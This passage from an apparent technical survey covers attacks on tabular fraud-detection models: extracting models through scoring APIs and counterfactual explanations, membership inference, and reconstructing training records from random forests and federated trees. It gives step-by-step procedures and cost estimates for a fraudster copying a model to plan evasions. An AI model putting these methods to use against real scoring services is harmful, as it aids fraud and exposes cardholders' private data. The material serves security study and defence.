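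A model with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 scores are enough. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models trained on public datasets this way. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy agreed with its target on all the inputs they tested. The number of queries did not depend on how many records the owner had used for training. At the lowest price Google then allowed model owners to charge, 50 cents per 1,000 queries, each copy would have cost less than 10 cents.

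An attacker can't solve directly for a neural network's parameters, but can train a copy on the returned scores until the copy reproduces them. For a small, 2,225-parameter network, Tramèr and colleagues reached 98.2% agreement with the original using 1,112 queries and 99.9% using 4,450.

These attacks assume that the attacker can set every feature. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked an Amazon service that recoded inputs before scoring them. They varied one input at a time to find where the output jumped, worked out the recoding, and copied an income model exactly with 1,485 queries. That recoding depended only on the input, whereas a fraud model's aggregated features depend on the card's past. An attacker can set "purchases in the last hour" to anything if the client calculates it and sends it with the payment. But if the service calculates it from its own records, the same payment gets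 different scores on different cards, and the equations contain inputs the attacker cannot see.

### Finding the tests inside a decision tree

Solving equations does not work on a decision tree, because its score stays constant within each leaf and then jumps. Tramèr and colleagues used the jumps. Two inputs that get different scores must have reached different leaves, so the score serves as a rough name for the leaf. Their path-finding attack works as follows:

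1. Submit any payment and note its score. Say a $300 payment scores 0.02.
2. Change one feature to the ends of its range. At $1,000 the score is 0.31, so the tree tests the amount somewhere in between.
3. Find the test by binary search. Ten queries locate it to the nearest dollar, here $500.
4. Do the same for every other feature, which gives all the conditions for reaching the first leaf.
5. Start again from a payment just across one of the tests, and continue until no unexplored leaf remains.

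A faster version of the attack leaves some fields blank. Tramèr and colleagues studied services that answered incomplete queries. One of these, BigML, stopped at the first test in the tree that needed a missing value and returned the score stored there, so an attacker could uncover the tree from the top down. The table shows three of the trees the researchers copied and the share of ordinary inputs on which each copy agreed with the original.

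| Tree | Leaves | Distinct outputs | Queries, all fields filled | Queries, blanks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applications | 26 | 25 | 1,722 (100%) | 1,150 (100%) |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 (87.2%) | 21,808 (99.7%) |
| US tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 (100%) | 29,609 (100%) |

The spam tree was harder to copy because many of its leaves shared an output, so the attack could miss a test that separated two of them. Path-finding does not work on random forests because their scores combine the outputs of many trees and so do not identify a single leaf.

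### When the answer is only yes or no

Without scores, an attacker has to find the decision boundary by trial and error. For logistic regression, Tramèr and colleagues used Lowd and Meek's line searches, which took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, about 50 times as many as solving the equations took. They also trained a rough copy, queried the points where it was least certain, and retrained it on the answers. After 827 queries on average, this copy agreed with the target on more than 99% of inputs. They did not try to copy trees from labels alone. They expected retraining to work poorly there because trees are usually grown one test at a time, and a small change in the data can produce a different tree.

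*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) applies active learning, the study of how to learn a task from as few labelled examples as possible, to copying models. For linear models, it cites a method that needs about 2d × log(1/ε) labels to bring the d parameters within ε of the true ones. With 20 features and an ε of 0.01, that is a few hundred queries at most. The paper also gives a method for decision trees and random forests that uses only the model's labels. This method goes through a pool of inputs and randomly decides whether to query each one, with changing odds. According to *TrEEStealer* (2026), it needs even more queries than path-finding and is only slightly more accurate.

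As in an evasion search, the most informative inputs lie close to the boundary, where the detector flags about half of them.

### Counterfactuals

Some services explain their decisions, and certain explanations let an attacker copy the model with far fewer queries. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision, such as "this loan would have been approved with $3,000 less debt". This is useful advice for a customer, but it also gives an attacker a point on the decision boundary that would otherwise take many queries to find.

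For a linear model, one counterfactual can be enough. Take the two-feature model again, and suppose that the service measures change as straight-line distance, with $100 counting as much as one recent purchase. It refuses a $900 payment with three recent purchases, and returns a $750 payment with none as the nearest one that it would accept. The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the change shows the weights. The amount moved by 1.5 units and the purchases by 3, so a recent purchase counts twice as much as $100. Since $750 with no purchases lies on the boundary, the attacker has all of it:

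amount / 100 + 2 × recent purchases = 7.5

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works with any number of features if the distance measure is smooth. If the service instead measures distance by adding up the sizes of the changes, the nearest point may differ in only one feature and reveal little about the others. The attacker then needs up to one more counterfactual than there are features. Some services return a point safely past the boundary, so that a small later change does not reverse the decision, and the attacker then also needs one ordinary query per counterfactual. The proofs assume that features can take any value and that the service finds the true nearest point. The result matters to banks because, as Otto and colleagues note, regulation often steers them towards linear models.

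Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to copy models this way. They submitted records to three neural networks, collected one counterfactual for each record, and trained copies on both. One network predicted which credit card customers in Taiwan would default. Its copy reached a fidelity of about 98% with 250 queries, whereas a copy trained on 4,948 ordinary answers reached 88.5%. The 88.5% overstates how much the second copy learned, because its predictions were correct for only 77.9% of customers, the same as predicting that nobody defaults (about 22% did).

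Counterfactuals avoid this failure because each one comes from the opposite class, so half of the copy's training examples are refusals. This would help even more with fraud, where nearly every ordinary answer is "genuine". The copies were worse when the attacker did not know what real records looked like. On census data, 1,000 queries gave a fidelity of about 85% with made-up records and about 94% with real ones.

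### Recovering a tree ensemble exactly

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) showed that counterfactuals, the nearest inputs that get a different decision, can reveal a tree ensemble completely. The attacker submits the midpoint of the range of possible inputs and asks for its counterfactual. Each feature that differs in the answer reveals a value at which the model tests that feature, so the attacker splits the range there and repeats the query in each part. If a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same decision.

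Suppose a model refuses payments over $400 from customers with more than three purchases that day, and that amounts run up to $1,000 and purchases up to ten. The first query, about $500 and five purchases, returns a counterfactual of $400 and five purchases. The second finds no counterfactual below $400, so the model approves everything in that range. The third, about $700 and five purchases, returns a counterfactual with three purchases. The last two confirm that, above $400, the model approves every payment with three or fewer purchases and refuses every payment with more. These five queries recover the model's decisions exactly, and the method works the same way if those decisions come from 100 trees instead of one.

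Khouna and colleagues tested forests on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records. A forest of 100 trees with about 6,900 nodes took 130 queries on average to copy, and forests of other sizes took between 74 and 148. Methods that train a copy on counterfactuals used 3,000 queries and reached 98% to 100% fidelity, but could not guarantee an exact match. The number of queries grew much more slowly than the number of nodes, roughly as its 0.38th power, because large forests contain repeated structure.

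Their worst-case analysis is less alarming for owners of large models. It compares the attack with someone who already knows the model and only has to confirm it, which takes at least 2n + 1 queries for a model with n distinct tests. The competitive ratio, the most by which the attack can exceed that minimum, is

(2 × (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1) … (s_m + 1) − 1) / (2n + 1)

where m is the number of features and s₁ is the number of tests on the first one. With one test on each of two features, the ratio is 7/5. With ten tests on each of five features, it is about 3,200, and the attack could need 322,101 queries. Khouna and colleagues proved that no method that keeps splitting the range in this way can have a better ratio.

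COMPAS has only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so forests trained on it had few distinct regions to find. A fraud model with dozens of continuous features could be much harder to copy. On credit data, the attack was run only on single trees. The attack also needs a service that returns the exact nearest counterfactual within any region the attacker specifies, which few real services would offer.

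### Explanations that rank features

More common explanations show which features mattered. SHAP, a widely used method, gives each feature a number for how far it pushed the score up or down. LIME fits a simple model around one input and reports ranges, such as an amount between $40 and $120. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) used both to copy models. The attacker starts with a few real records, requests an explanation of each, changes the features ranked highest, and submits the altered records.

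*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of this attack helped, using six public datasets and five types of model, mostly with 1,000 queries. Choosing features at random worked as well as following the SHAP or LIME rankings. Random choice gave slightly higher fidelity on average, by 0.16 percentage points compared with SHAP and 0.64 compared with LIME, but both differences were within the margin of error.

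Using the edges of LIME's ranges to choose new values to test raised the copy's fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points on a dataset about crops. But by default, LIME places these edges at the quartiles of a background sample, the three values that divide it into four equal parts. The edges come from the data rather than the model, so an attacker can calculate them from other records. Edges from the attacker's own sample worked as well as the service's, and for some crop models one record per class was enough. The service's edges kept a clear advantage, of 5.4 points, only when the attacker had no records from more than half of the classes.

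Magara and colleagues then built an attack, also called Cutpurse, that uses no explanations. It calculates its own quartiles, generates records unlike those already tried, and runs short binary searches between pairs of records that got opposite decisions. On datasets with continuous features, its fidelity was 16.3 points higher than *AUTOLYCUS* without LIME's edges and 6.9 points higher than *AUTOLYCUS* with them. On purely categorical datasets, it did 2.5 points worse. Payment records contain both kinds of feature. Withholding LIME's edges would therefore do little to stop an attacker who has a few real transactions. Counterfactuals have no such substitute because they are calculated from the model itself.

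Cutpurse's copies are far from exact, with an average fidelity of 80% even though the attacker knew the type of model and saw its output probabilities. On census income data, fidelity was 87.5% for a random forest and 71.2% for a single decision tree.

### Copying without real data

Most of these attackers began with real records. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that much of the success reported for extraction comes from the attacker's own data, and that tests should focus on attackers who have almost none. A merchant has records of many genuine payments, but an outsider may have no records.

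Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021), in *First to Possess His Statistics*, tested an attacker who knows only public statistics. Their method, TEMPEST, draws each numerical feature from a normal distribution with a published mean and variance, submits the invented records to the model, and trains a copy on the probabilities it returns. Against a small neural network that predicted incomes from 14 features, the copy's fidelity was about 80% after 20 queries and 88% after 100, and was no higher after 500. On heart data with 279 features and 16 classes, fidelity was 70% after 1,900 queries.

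In these tests, the "public" statistics came from part of the same dataset. When Tasumi and colleagues looked for real published figures for a diabetes model, they found the mean and variance of only five of its eight features, and only for people with the disease. Fidelity fell by about 30 points. Payments look more like this case, since an outsider might find the average card purchase in official statistics but not the averages of a bank's aggregated features.

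More recent methods train a second network to generate useful records. *TabKD* (2026) explains that these methods work better on images than on tables because table columns differ in type and scale. A tree ensemble also has no gradient to guide the second network. TabExtractor, a 2025 method that works despite the missing gradient, tends to produce the same few kinds of record when there are many features.

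None of these studies copied a model trained on payment fraud. The credit-default tests are close in subject, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks through explanations, describes another similar case, in which Kuppa and Le-Khac copied gradient-boosted trees and neural networks trained on tables of security data. Counterfactuals gave them better copies than predictions alone. Real fraud models would be harder to copy because refusals are rare and aggregated features depend on history the attacker cannot see, but nobody seems to have measured how much these difficulties slow an attacker down.

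### When copying beats probing

Copying a model costs a lot at the start and saves queries later. Counting queries alone, it beats probing the target directly if

E < N × q

where E is the number of queries needed to build the copy, N the number of separate evasions the attacker will plan before the model changes, and q the number of queries each would take by probing. Tramèr and colleagues had a clear example from a different attack, which reconstructs the faces in a face recognition model's training data. Working directly on the model took about 20,600 queries per face. Copying it first took 41,216 queries, after which every face was free. For one face, copying would have doubled the number of queries, but for all 40 it cut them about twentyfold.

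A scoring service open to many merchants is the best case for a fraudster. Someone who signs up as a merchant, or takes over a merchant's account, gets numerical scores without risking a card on each query. Even at five cents a score, 1,000 queries would cost $50, so the attacker could afford to make a new copy after each update. If the operator uses the same model for every merchant, a copy made through one account helps the attacker plan frauds against all the others. If a service ran a logistic model on only the 15 data fields that Feedzai asks for in some uses, 16 scores would reveal the whole model. A service that draws on a whole network's transactions almost certainly has hidden inputs and a more complicated model, so an attacker would get a rougher copy.

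Copying a model through live payments is expensive. If each test costs 10 cents and each refusal another $20, as in the earlier example of a search for a spending limit, the 2,050 label-only queries needed to copy an average logistic model would cost about $20,700 with half of them refused. Finding one spending limit directly cost at most $44.50, so copying would save money only for a fraudster who needed more than 460 such limits from the same version of the model. A tree ensemble would probably take more queries, and 1,000 refusals in a short time could well lead the bank to change the model before the copy was finished. Even a perfect copy would not show the fraudster the recent history of the next stolen card.

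## Finding out whether a record was in the training data

The scores that help a fraudster copy a model can also reveal whose payments were used to train it. In membership inference, an attacker who already holds a record tries to work out whether it was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the attack against machine-learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) and tested it on commercial services run by Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's inclusion is itself sensitive.

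### What membership reveals

The attacker already has the payment's details, so they learn little about it beyond which institution's records it was in. If a single bank trained the model, membership means that the payer was that bank's customer. Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, give the example of a cancer centre that offers an online prediction service. An employer enters a job applicant's health details, infers from the answer that the applicant is a patient there, and hires someone else.

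With a consortium's model, learning that a person's record was in the training data shows only that the person dealt with one of the members. An insider can narrow this down because they know their own bank's records. In a federation of two banks, any other record in the training data must come from the second bank. In a federation the size of Swift's trial, it could come from any of twelve. Truex and colleagues found that joint training exposes participants' records to this kind of attack by other participants.

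Membership is more sensitive when the record is labeled as fraud. If the record is a purchase on a stolen card, the label means the cardholder was reported as a victim. If it is a loan application or an account that received stolen money, the label may mean a bank reported the person as a fraudster. An attacker who does not know the label can run the test once with each possible label.

Knowing that a record was in the training data can also help an adversary guess whether it is a fraud. Developers often discard most genuine payments so that frauds make up a larger share of the training data. If a developer keeps every fraud in the two-day card dataset and an equal number of genuine payments, a record from the training data has an even chance of being a fraud, compared with about one in 600 in the full dataset.

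### The likelihood-ratio attack

Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. The simplest attack therefore sets one cutoff and treats every record above it as a member. This works badly because some payments are easy to classify, and any reasonable model will be confident about them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare the target's confidence with what is normal for that particular record:

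1. Collect data similar to the target's training data and draw many random samples from it.
2. On each sample, train one model that includes the record and one that leaves it out. Researchers call these stand-ins shadow models.
3. Get each shadow model's confidence p in the record's true label, and convert it to log-odds, φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). These follow a bell curve much more closely than p does.
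4. Fit one bell curve to the log-odds from the models that included the record, and another to the rest.
5. Get the target's confidence in the true label, convert it in the same way, and compute

Λ = height of the "included" curve at φ / height of the "left out" curve at φ

6. Treat the record as a member if Λ is above a cutoff, set high enough to keep false accusations rare.

Suppose shadow models trained with the $900 laptop purchase, labelled as fraud, give it log-odds averaging 2 (a fraud score of about 0.88), while those trained without it average 0 (a score of 0.5). Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model scores the purchase at 0.9, its log-odds are 2.2. At that value, the curve for models trained with the purchase is about 11 times as high as the curve for models trained without it, so the evidence favours membership by about 11 to 1. An ordinary $30 grocery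 payment would score near zero whether or not its record was in the training data. Its two curves almost coincide, so the ratio stays close to 1 and the attacker learns almost nothing.

Training the shadow models takes the most computation. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most of their datasets, although one set of models can be used to test many records. A version that needs less computation trains only models that leave the record out, and checks whether the target's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack with the same number of models.

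### How often an accusation is right

An attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Many earlier studies instead reported accuracy on a pool in which half the records were members. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks to show that a harmful attack can have the same accuracy as a harmless one. The harmful attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The harmless one has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person.

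On a standard set of small photographs, the simple cutoff attack was 59.4% accurate and the likelihood-ratio attack 63.8%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, the simple attack identified 0.0% of members and the likelihood-ratio attack 8.4%. In a separate run, Carlini and colleagues examined the 1% of photographs that the simple attack ranked as most likely to be members, and only about 48% of them were. The simple attack was good at recognising non-members, which is much less useful to an attacker.

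Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations if few of the people tested are members. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and someone runs it on 100,000 people, of whom 1% are in the training data. It flags 100 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 others, so an accusation is right about half the time. In general,

share of accusations that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

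where TPR and FPR are the two rates and π is the prior, the chance of membership before the test. The table changes one number at a time.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Prior | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 50% | 99% |

The dangerous case is the last row, where an attacker who already has good reason to suspect that a particular person's record was in the training data can become nearly certain of it. An attacker who tests a list of strangers will mostly flag the wrong people.

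Attacks are still improving. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) describes one that raises the true-positive rate by over 25% compared with strong earlier attacks when false positives are rare. A 25% higher true-positive rate would raise the 50% in the first row to 56%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 67%.

### Results for tree models

Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, ran the likelihood-ratio attack against decision trees, random forests and XGBoost on six datasets, most of them medical. They tried about 73,600 combinations of model, dataset and settings. The settings that leaked most on one dataset also tended to leak most on the others, so Preen and Smith could write simple rules for spotting the riskiest fifth before training anything. These are the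 broadest rules for each type of model:

| Model | Settings among the riskiest fifth |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | More than 7 levels deep, with leaves allowed to hold 7 or fewer records |
| Random forest | More than 3 levels deep, more than 35 trees, each split choosing from a random subset of the features |
| XGBoost | More than 3 levels deep, more than 12 trees, a low minimum weight of records per leaf (3 or less) |

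Preen and Smith derived the rules from one dataset. On the other five, the rules identified 78% to 98% of the riskiest settings. XGBoost's usual defaults (100 trees, six levels, a minimum weight of 1) meet the XGBoost rule for risky settings, so a bank that never changes them is using settings classed as risky.

Changing a model's settings can reduce leakage without lowering its accuracy much. Leakage rose with the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data, but was only weakly related to its accuracy on new data. For random forests on one dataset, ruling out the riskiest settings lowered the models' best ROC-AUC by 0.005 and the attack's ROC-AUC by 0.13.

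The attack seldom identified anyone with confidence, though. It beat random guessing by a statistically significant margin in only 451 of the 73,600 combinations at a false-positive rate of 1%, and in 97 at a rate of 0.1%. This is partly because the samples were small. Four of the datasets had between 583 and 5,000 records, so a rate of 0.1% allows a handful of false positives at most, which makes it hard to tell whether the attack did better than chance. "Riskiest fifth" is also only a ranking within each dataset. Preen and Smith stress that their checks can rule a model out but cannot certify one as safe.

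*Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs no shadow models. The attacker collects records that were not in the training data and gets the target model's confidence in the true label of each. They then train a single model to predict, from a record's features, the confidence that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed. A new record counts as a member if the target's confidence in its true label is above this predicted level. The false-positive rate is 1% by design, and the attacker does not need to know what type of model the target is.

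Against boosted trees, this method did about as well as the likelihood-ratio attack with 16 to 64 shadow models. On four public datasets of around 5,000 records, precision was 83% to 88% at a false-positive rate of 1%. On four tasks from US census surveys, with around 20,000 records each, precision was 56% to 85% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

Those figures assume equal numbers of members and non-members. A precision of 83% to 88% then corresponds to a true-positive rate of only 5% to 7%. If only 1% of the tested records were members, just 5% to 7% of the records flagged as members would be correct. On the census task of predicting income, the attack found about 0.65% of members and wrongly flagged 0.5% of non-members, which is barely better than chance. A bank's training set may hold millions of payments, and a single record usually affects the model less in a larger set.

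*Training data membership inference via Gaussian process meta-modeling* (2025) tested an attack on real card fraud. It took all 492 frauds and 492 genuine payments from the two-day card dataset and trained XGBoost on 60% of them. The attack judged batches of payments instead of single ones. For each batch, it measured the model's accuracy and certainty, the average of each feature, and how much the model's outputs changed after a few more rounds of training on that batch. A second classifier was trained on these measurements to identify batches from the training data. It correctly identified 37 of 40 such batches and wrongly flagged 7 of 40 others.

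This is weak evidence that a fraud model would expose an individual. The attacker needed examples of known members to train the second classifier, and needed the model itself to continue its training. A consortium member would have the model, but an outsider would not. The test was also easier than it looks, because the same payments almost certainly appeared in both the classifier's training batches and its test batches. The 80 test batches were a fifth of the total, so there were about 400 batches, and the roughly 200 non-member batches came from only about 197 held-out payments.

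### Why unusual records are the most exposed

A single unusual record can visibly change a decision tree. Suppose the training data contains one fraud at a rural petrol station at four in the morning, and the tree gives it a leaf of its own, with a fraud score of 1. Without that record, the tree would not have split there, and the same payment would land among genuine purchases and score close to 0. Removing one of 500 similar grocery payments from a leaf would barely change its score. Preen and Smith's rules cover the settings that let a model create such small leaves.

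Carlini and colleagues saw the same pattern in neural networks. They trained 1,024 models on random halves of a set of photographs and found that leaving out a picture changed the model's treatment of it a great deal for some pictures and hardly at all for others. They also re-ran an older attack by Long and colleagues that makes confident guesses only about the most isolated 10% of records. Its overall accuracy was 53.5%, the lowest of any attack they compared, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified 2.2% of the training records, more than any other earlier attack on those photographs.

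Frauds are rare and varied, so one would expect them to be easier than genuine payments to identify as training records. The test on card fraud cannot confirm this, because every batch mixed the two. Some frauds also closely resemble each other. A card-testing run can leave thousands of nearly identical small payments, which makes each one hard to single out. A one-off fraud with a strange combination of features is the most likely to stand out, and its victim may also be the easiest to recognise from the details.

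*Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (Capano and Böhler, 2026) suggests filtering out records that a model is prone to memorise, but warns that others may then become exposed in their place. A fraud team that did this would also lose its rarest examples.

### Records in a foundation model's context

Tabular foundation models make the attack easier, because the private records are in the model's context for every prediction. The attacker can also swap the context of a public model in seconds instead of training shadow models.

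Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, tested TabPFN on five small public datasets with four kinds of attacker. Some could see the model's scores and others only its decisions, and some could also add records of their own to the context. At a false-positive rate of 1%, where random guessing would find 1% of members, they found:

| The attacker sees | Can add records? | Method | Members identified |
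|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | No | Alter the record slightly and count how often the decision stays the same | 1.4% |
| Scores | No | Likelihood-ratio attack | 9.9% |
| Decisions | Yes | Add copies with the wrong label until the decision flips | 29.7% |
| Scores | Yes | Add wrongly labelled copies, then run the likelihood-ratio attack | 75.4% |

The wrong labels work because a member's true record is also in the context and pulls the prediction back toward the correct label. If the record is not a member, the context contains only the wrongly labelled copies. On a dataset of German loan applicants, the likelihood-ratio attack alone found 4.7% of members. Adding five wrongly labelled copies raised that to 61.4%, and twenty raised it to 99.8%. Results varied a good deal, and on a dataset of blood donors twenty copies found only 15.0% of members.

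A bank that contributes to a pooled context could add copies like this. An outside client of a scoring service normally could not, so the lower figures are more relevant to outside clients. Larger contexts reduced the leakage in some cases but did not eliminate it. Using scores alone, the attack found 8.6% of members in a bank-marketing dataset of 45,211 records and 3.8% in a census dataset of 48,842.

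An attack's average accuracy can hide people whose records are almost completely exposed. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) attacked the current versions of TabPFN and TabICL using 1,014 records about the health of pregnant women. They drew 4,000 contexts of 507 records each, so that every record was in half of them, and measured the risk for each record separately. The attack was close to 100% accurate on the most vulnerable records, compared with 50% for guessing. This attacker was unusually well informed, because all the contexts came from the same 1,014 records as the context under attack. Both teams also built versions with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how well any such attack can do.

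Records are harder to detect when a developer uses them to adjust a foundation model's parameters. Capano and Böhler, researchers at the software company SAP, fine-tuned a model called ConTextTab on ten tasks. They then gave it a context made only of copies of the target record, one for each possible label. This context gives no clue to the true label, so a model that still favours it must have memorised it. They found moderate signs of memorisation in eight tasks, but they had encouraged it by training on the same records for up to 500 rounds. Under more realistic training, with several datasets mixed and records drawn at random, the signs remained in only one task.

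### What the attacker must already have

All the attacks on single records require the attacker to already have the record, normally with its label. Most also need numerical scores. Attacks using only the model's decisions reached 1.4% in the TabPFN test, hardly more than guessing, so a thief at a checkout is unlikely to learn much this way. The likelihood-ratio attack also needs similar data, and it works less well if the shadow models are much simpler than the target. A member of a consortium is in the best position because it has the model, knows the model's type, and can use its own customers' payments as the similar data.

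The record itself may be the hardest thing for an attacker to get. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) points out that attacks usually assume an exact copy, and studies an attacker who has only some of the features. This is a serious obstacle with fraud models because their inputs include features aggregated from the customer's history. A shop knows the amount and time of a purchase, but not these aggregates. If a scoring service computes them itself, the attacker cannot recreate the record by resubmitting an old payment, because the customer's history has since changed. The customer's own bank could calculate most of the aggregates, but it usually already knows what membership would reveal.

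### Why a match is not proof

Bertran and colleagues suggest using their attack to audit models. A bank, for example, might want to show that a vendor trained on its data without permission. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that an attack cannot show this. To convince a third party, the bank must show that the attack would rarely flag a model that had never used the data. To measure that rate, the bank would need models identical to the vendor's except for the disputed records, and it cannot build them without knowing what else the vendor trained on. The argument concerns large models trained on web data, and retraining those also takes too much computation. Retraining a fraud model takes little computation, but the rest of its training data is just as secret.

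Rezaei and Liu (2022) report a second problem in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. Attacks often wrongly identify records as training data because they closely resemble ones that were. An attack may therefore show that a model memorised a small group of similar records without showing which of them were in the training data. Many payments closely resemble one another. Thousands of people pay for the same subscription on the same day, and two victims of one scam may have almost identical records.

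Zhang and colleagues describe three sounder kinds of evidence: recovering the data from the model, watermarking the data in advance, and planting records called canaries. To use a canary, a bank would invent many equally plausible records, choose one at random and put only that one in its data. If the vendor's model reacts far more strongly to the chosen record than to the unused ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the unused records show how often a false match occurs.

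Testing a whole dataset at once gives a stronger signal than testing one record. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, combined hundreds of measurements of how a foundation model responds to altered versions of a table. Individual measurements were weak evidence, but together they separated tables used in pretraining from others with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99, depending on the model. An outside data owner has to compare the result for their table with results for tables that the model is known not to have used. If the owner's table differs from those for another reason, it could be mistaken for one used in pretraining, so the difficulty that Zhang and colleagues describe remains.

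None of this protects someone whose employer or former partner runs the test. The tester does not have to convince a court, and may act on a match that is as likely to be wrong as right.

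## Recovering training records and facts about an institution

An attacker who runs a membership test must already hold the record being tested. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker works out the records from the model or from the messages that institutions exchange during training. Tree ensembles are especially exposed because their parameters contain facts about the training records.

### What a tree stores about its training data

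Scikit-learn, a popular free machine-learning library, stores in every node of a decision tree the number of training records of each class that reached it. Suppose one leaf receives only payments over $500 with a foreign address, and its counts are three genuine payments and one fraud. Anyone with the model then knows that the training data contained exactly four such payments, one of them fraudulent. Another tree sorts the same payments by different tests, and both sets of counts must fit the same records.

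Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, illustrate this with two trees and four records. Here are their records, with payment features in place of the numbered ones:

| Payment | Foreign address | At night | New device | Over $500 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | yes | genuine |
| B | yes | no | no | no | genuine |
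| C | no | yes | no | no | fraud |
| D | yes | no | yes | yes | fraud |

The first tree does not use the address. Its counts show that both genuine payments took place by day on a known device, that one fraud came from a new device, and that the other took place at night. The second tree does not use the device. Its counts show one fraud at night and one by day, and the daytime fraud had a foreign address and an amount over $500. Only one fraud took place at night, so the fraud from the new device must be the daytime one. The attacker now has every feature of payment D. Neither tree tests the address or amount of the night-time fraud, so the attacker needs more trees to find those.

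### Solving for the records behind a random forest

Ferry and colleagues automate this reasoning with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of rules. The unknowns are each record's features, its class and the leaf it reached in each tree. The main rules are:

- The records in each leaf must match the stored count for each class.
- A record in a leaf must pass every test on the path to that leaf.
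- A record must have the same features in every tree.

Any solution is a dataset that could have produced the forest. Ferry and colleagues proved that finding one is NP-complete, but the solver found one in most of the cases they tried.

Random forests usually add a complication called bootstrap sampling. From N records, the training program draws N at random for each tree and may draw the same record more than once. With 100 records, a given record is missing from about 37% of the trees and appears at least twice in about 26%. The counts then include repeats, and many different datasets fit them. The attack looks for the most probable one by maximising

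sum over all trees and records of ln p(b)

where b is the number of times a record appears in a tree's sample and p(b) is the probability of that number.

The researchers drew 100 records at a time from three public datasets covering criminal records, census incomes and credit card defaults, each with 15 to 22 yes-or-no features. Without bootstrap sampling, the attack recovered every feature of every record from the deepest forests. With 100 trees, it took between 101 and 196 seconds on average. With bootstrap sampling, it recovered about 90% to 95% of the data, and adding trees eventually stopped improving recovery. On the credit card data, it often found no solution within the time limit when the forest had 100 trees of unlimited depth. Bootstrap sampling is a common default, so these weaker results are more relevant to a bank. Bootstrap sampling protects the records by hiding how often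 each tree used each one. When the researchers gave the attack good estimates of those counts, it came much closer to full recovery.

The attack took much longer on larger datasets. Without bootstrap sampling, it still made almost no errors on up to 1,500 criminal records, 750 census records and 500 credit card records. The largest runs averaged about two hours on the criminal records, four hours on the census records and under two hours on the credit card records, and the solver's software could not accept bigger problems. The time grew with the number of records raised to a power between 1.4 and 2.4, depending on the dataset. A bank's training set may hold many millions of records. If that growth continued, one million would take roughly ten years on the census data and 16,000 years on the credit card data.

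Such a long extrapolation is only a rough guide, and solvers keep improving. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that solvers of a related type have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. An attacker may not need the whole dataset. If a fraud is the only training record in a leaf, the path to that leaf reveals part of the record without any solver, although it gives an amount only as a range between the thresholds of two tests.

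Knowing some features of every record helped the attack recover the remaining features, but knowing some complete records hardly helped it recover the other records. A consortium member would therefore gain little from using its own records. Repeated releases may be a greater risk. Vidal and Ferry note that several models trained on the same data reveal more than one does, and a consortium that issues a new forest each quarter, trained on largely the same payments, would give an attacker several sets of counts to combine. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) extends the attack to forests trained with differential privacy.

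### Reading other members' trees

In a federation, an attacker can access the trees during training. Federated averaging does not work on decision trees, so federated software shares the trees themselves or the statistics needed to build them. *TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by one member who follows the rules of the federation but studies everything it receives. Secure aggregation does not stop this attack, because it hides members' updates from the server, while the attacker uses what the server sends back.

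The researchers attacked gradient-boosted trees in five systems, which reveal different amounts:

| System | What every member receives | Whose records the attack targets |
|---|---|---|
| FedXGBllr | Each member's complete set of trees | One member's |
| Flower, bagging | New trees from all members in each round | One member's |
| Flower, cyclic | Trees that members add in turn | One member's |
| NVIDIA FLARE | Training statistics summed over all members | The whole federation's |
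| FedTree | Tests and summed statistics for each node | The whole federation's |

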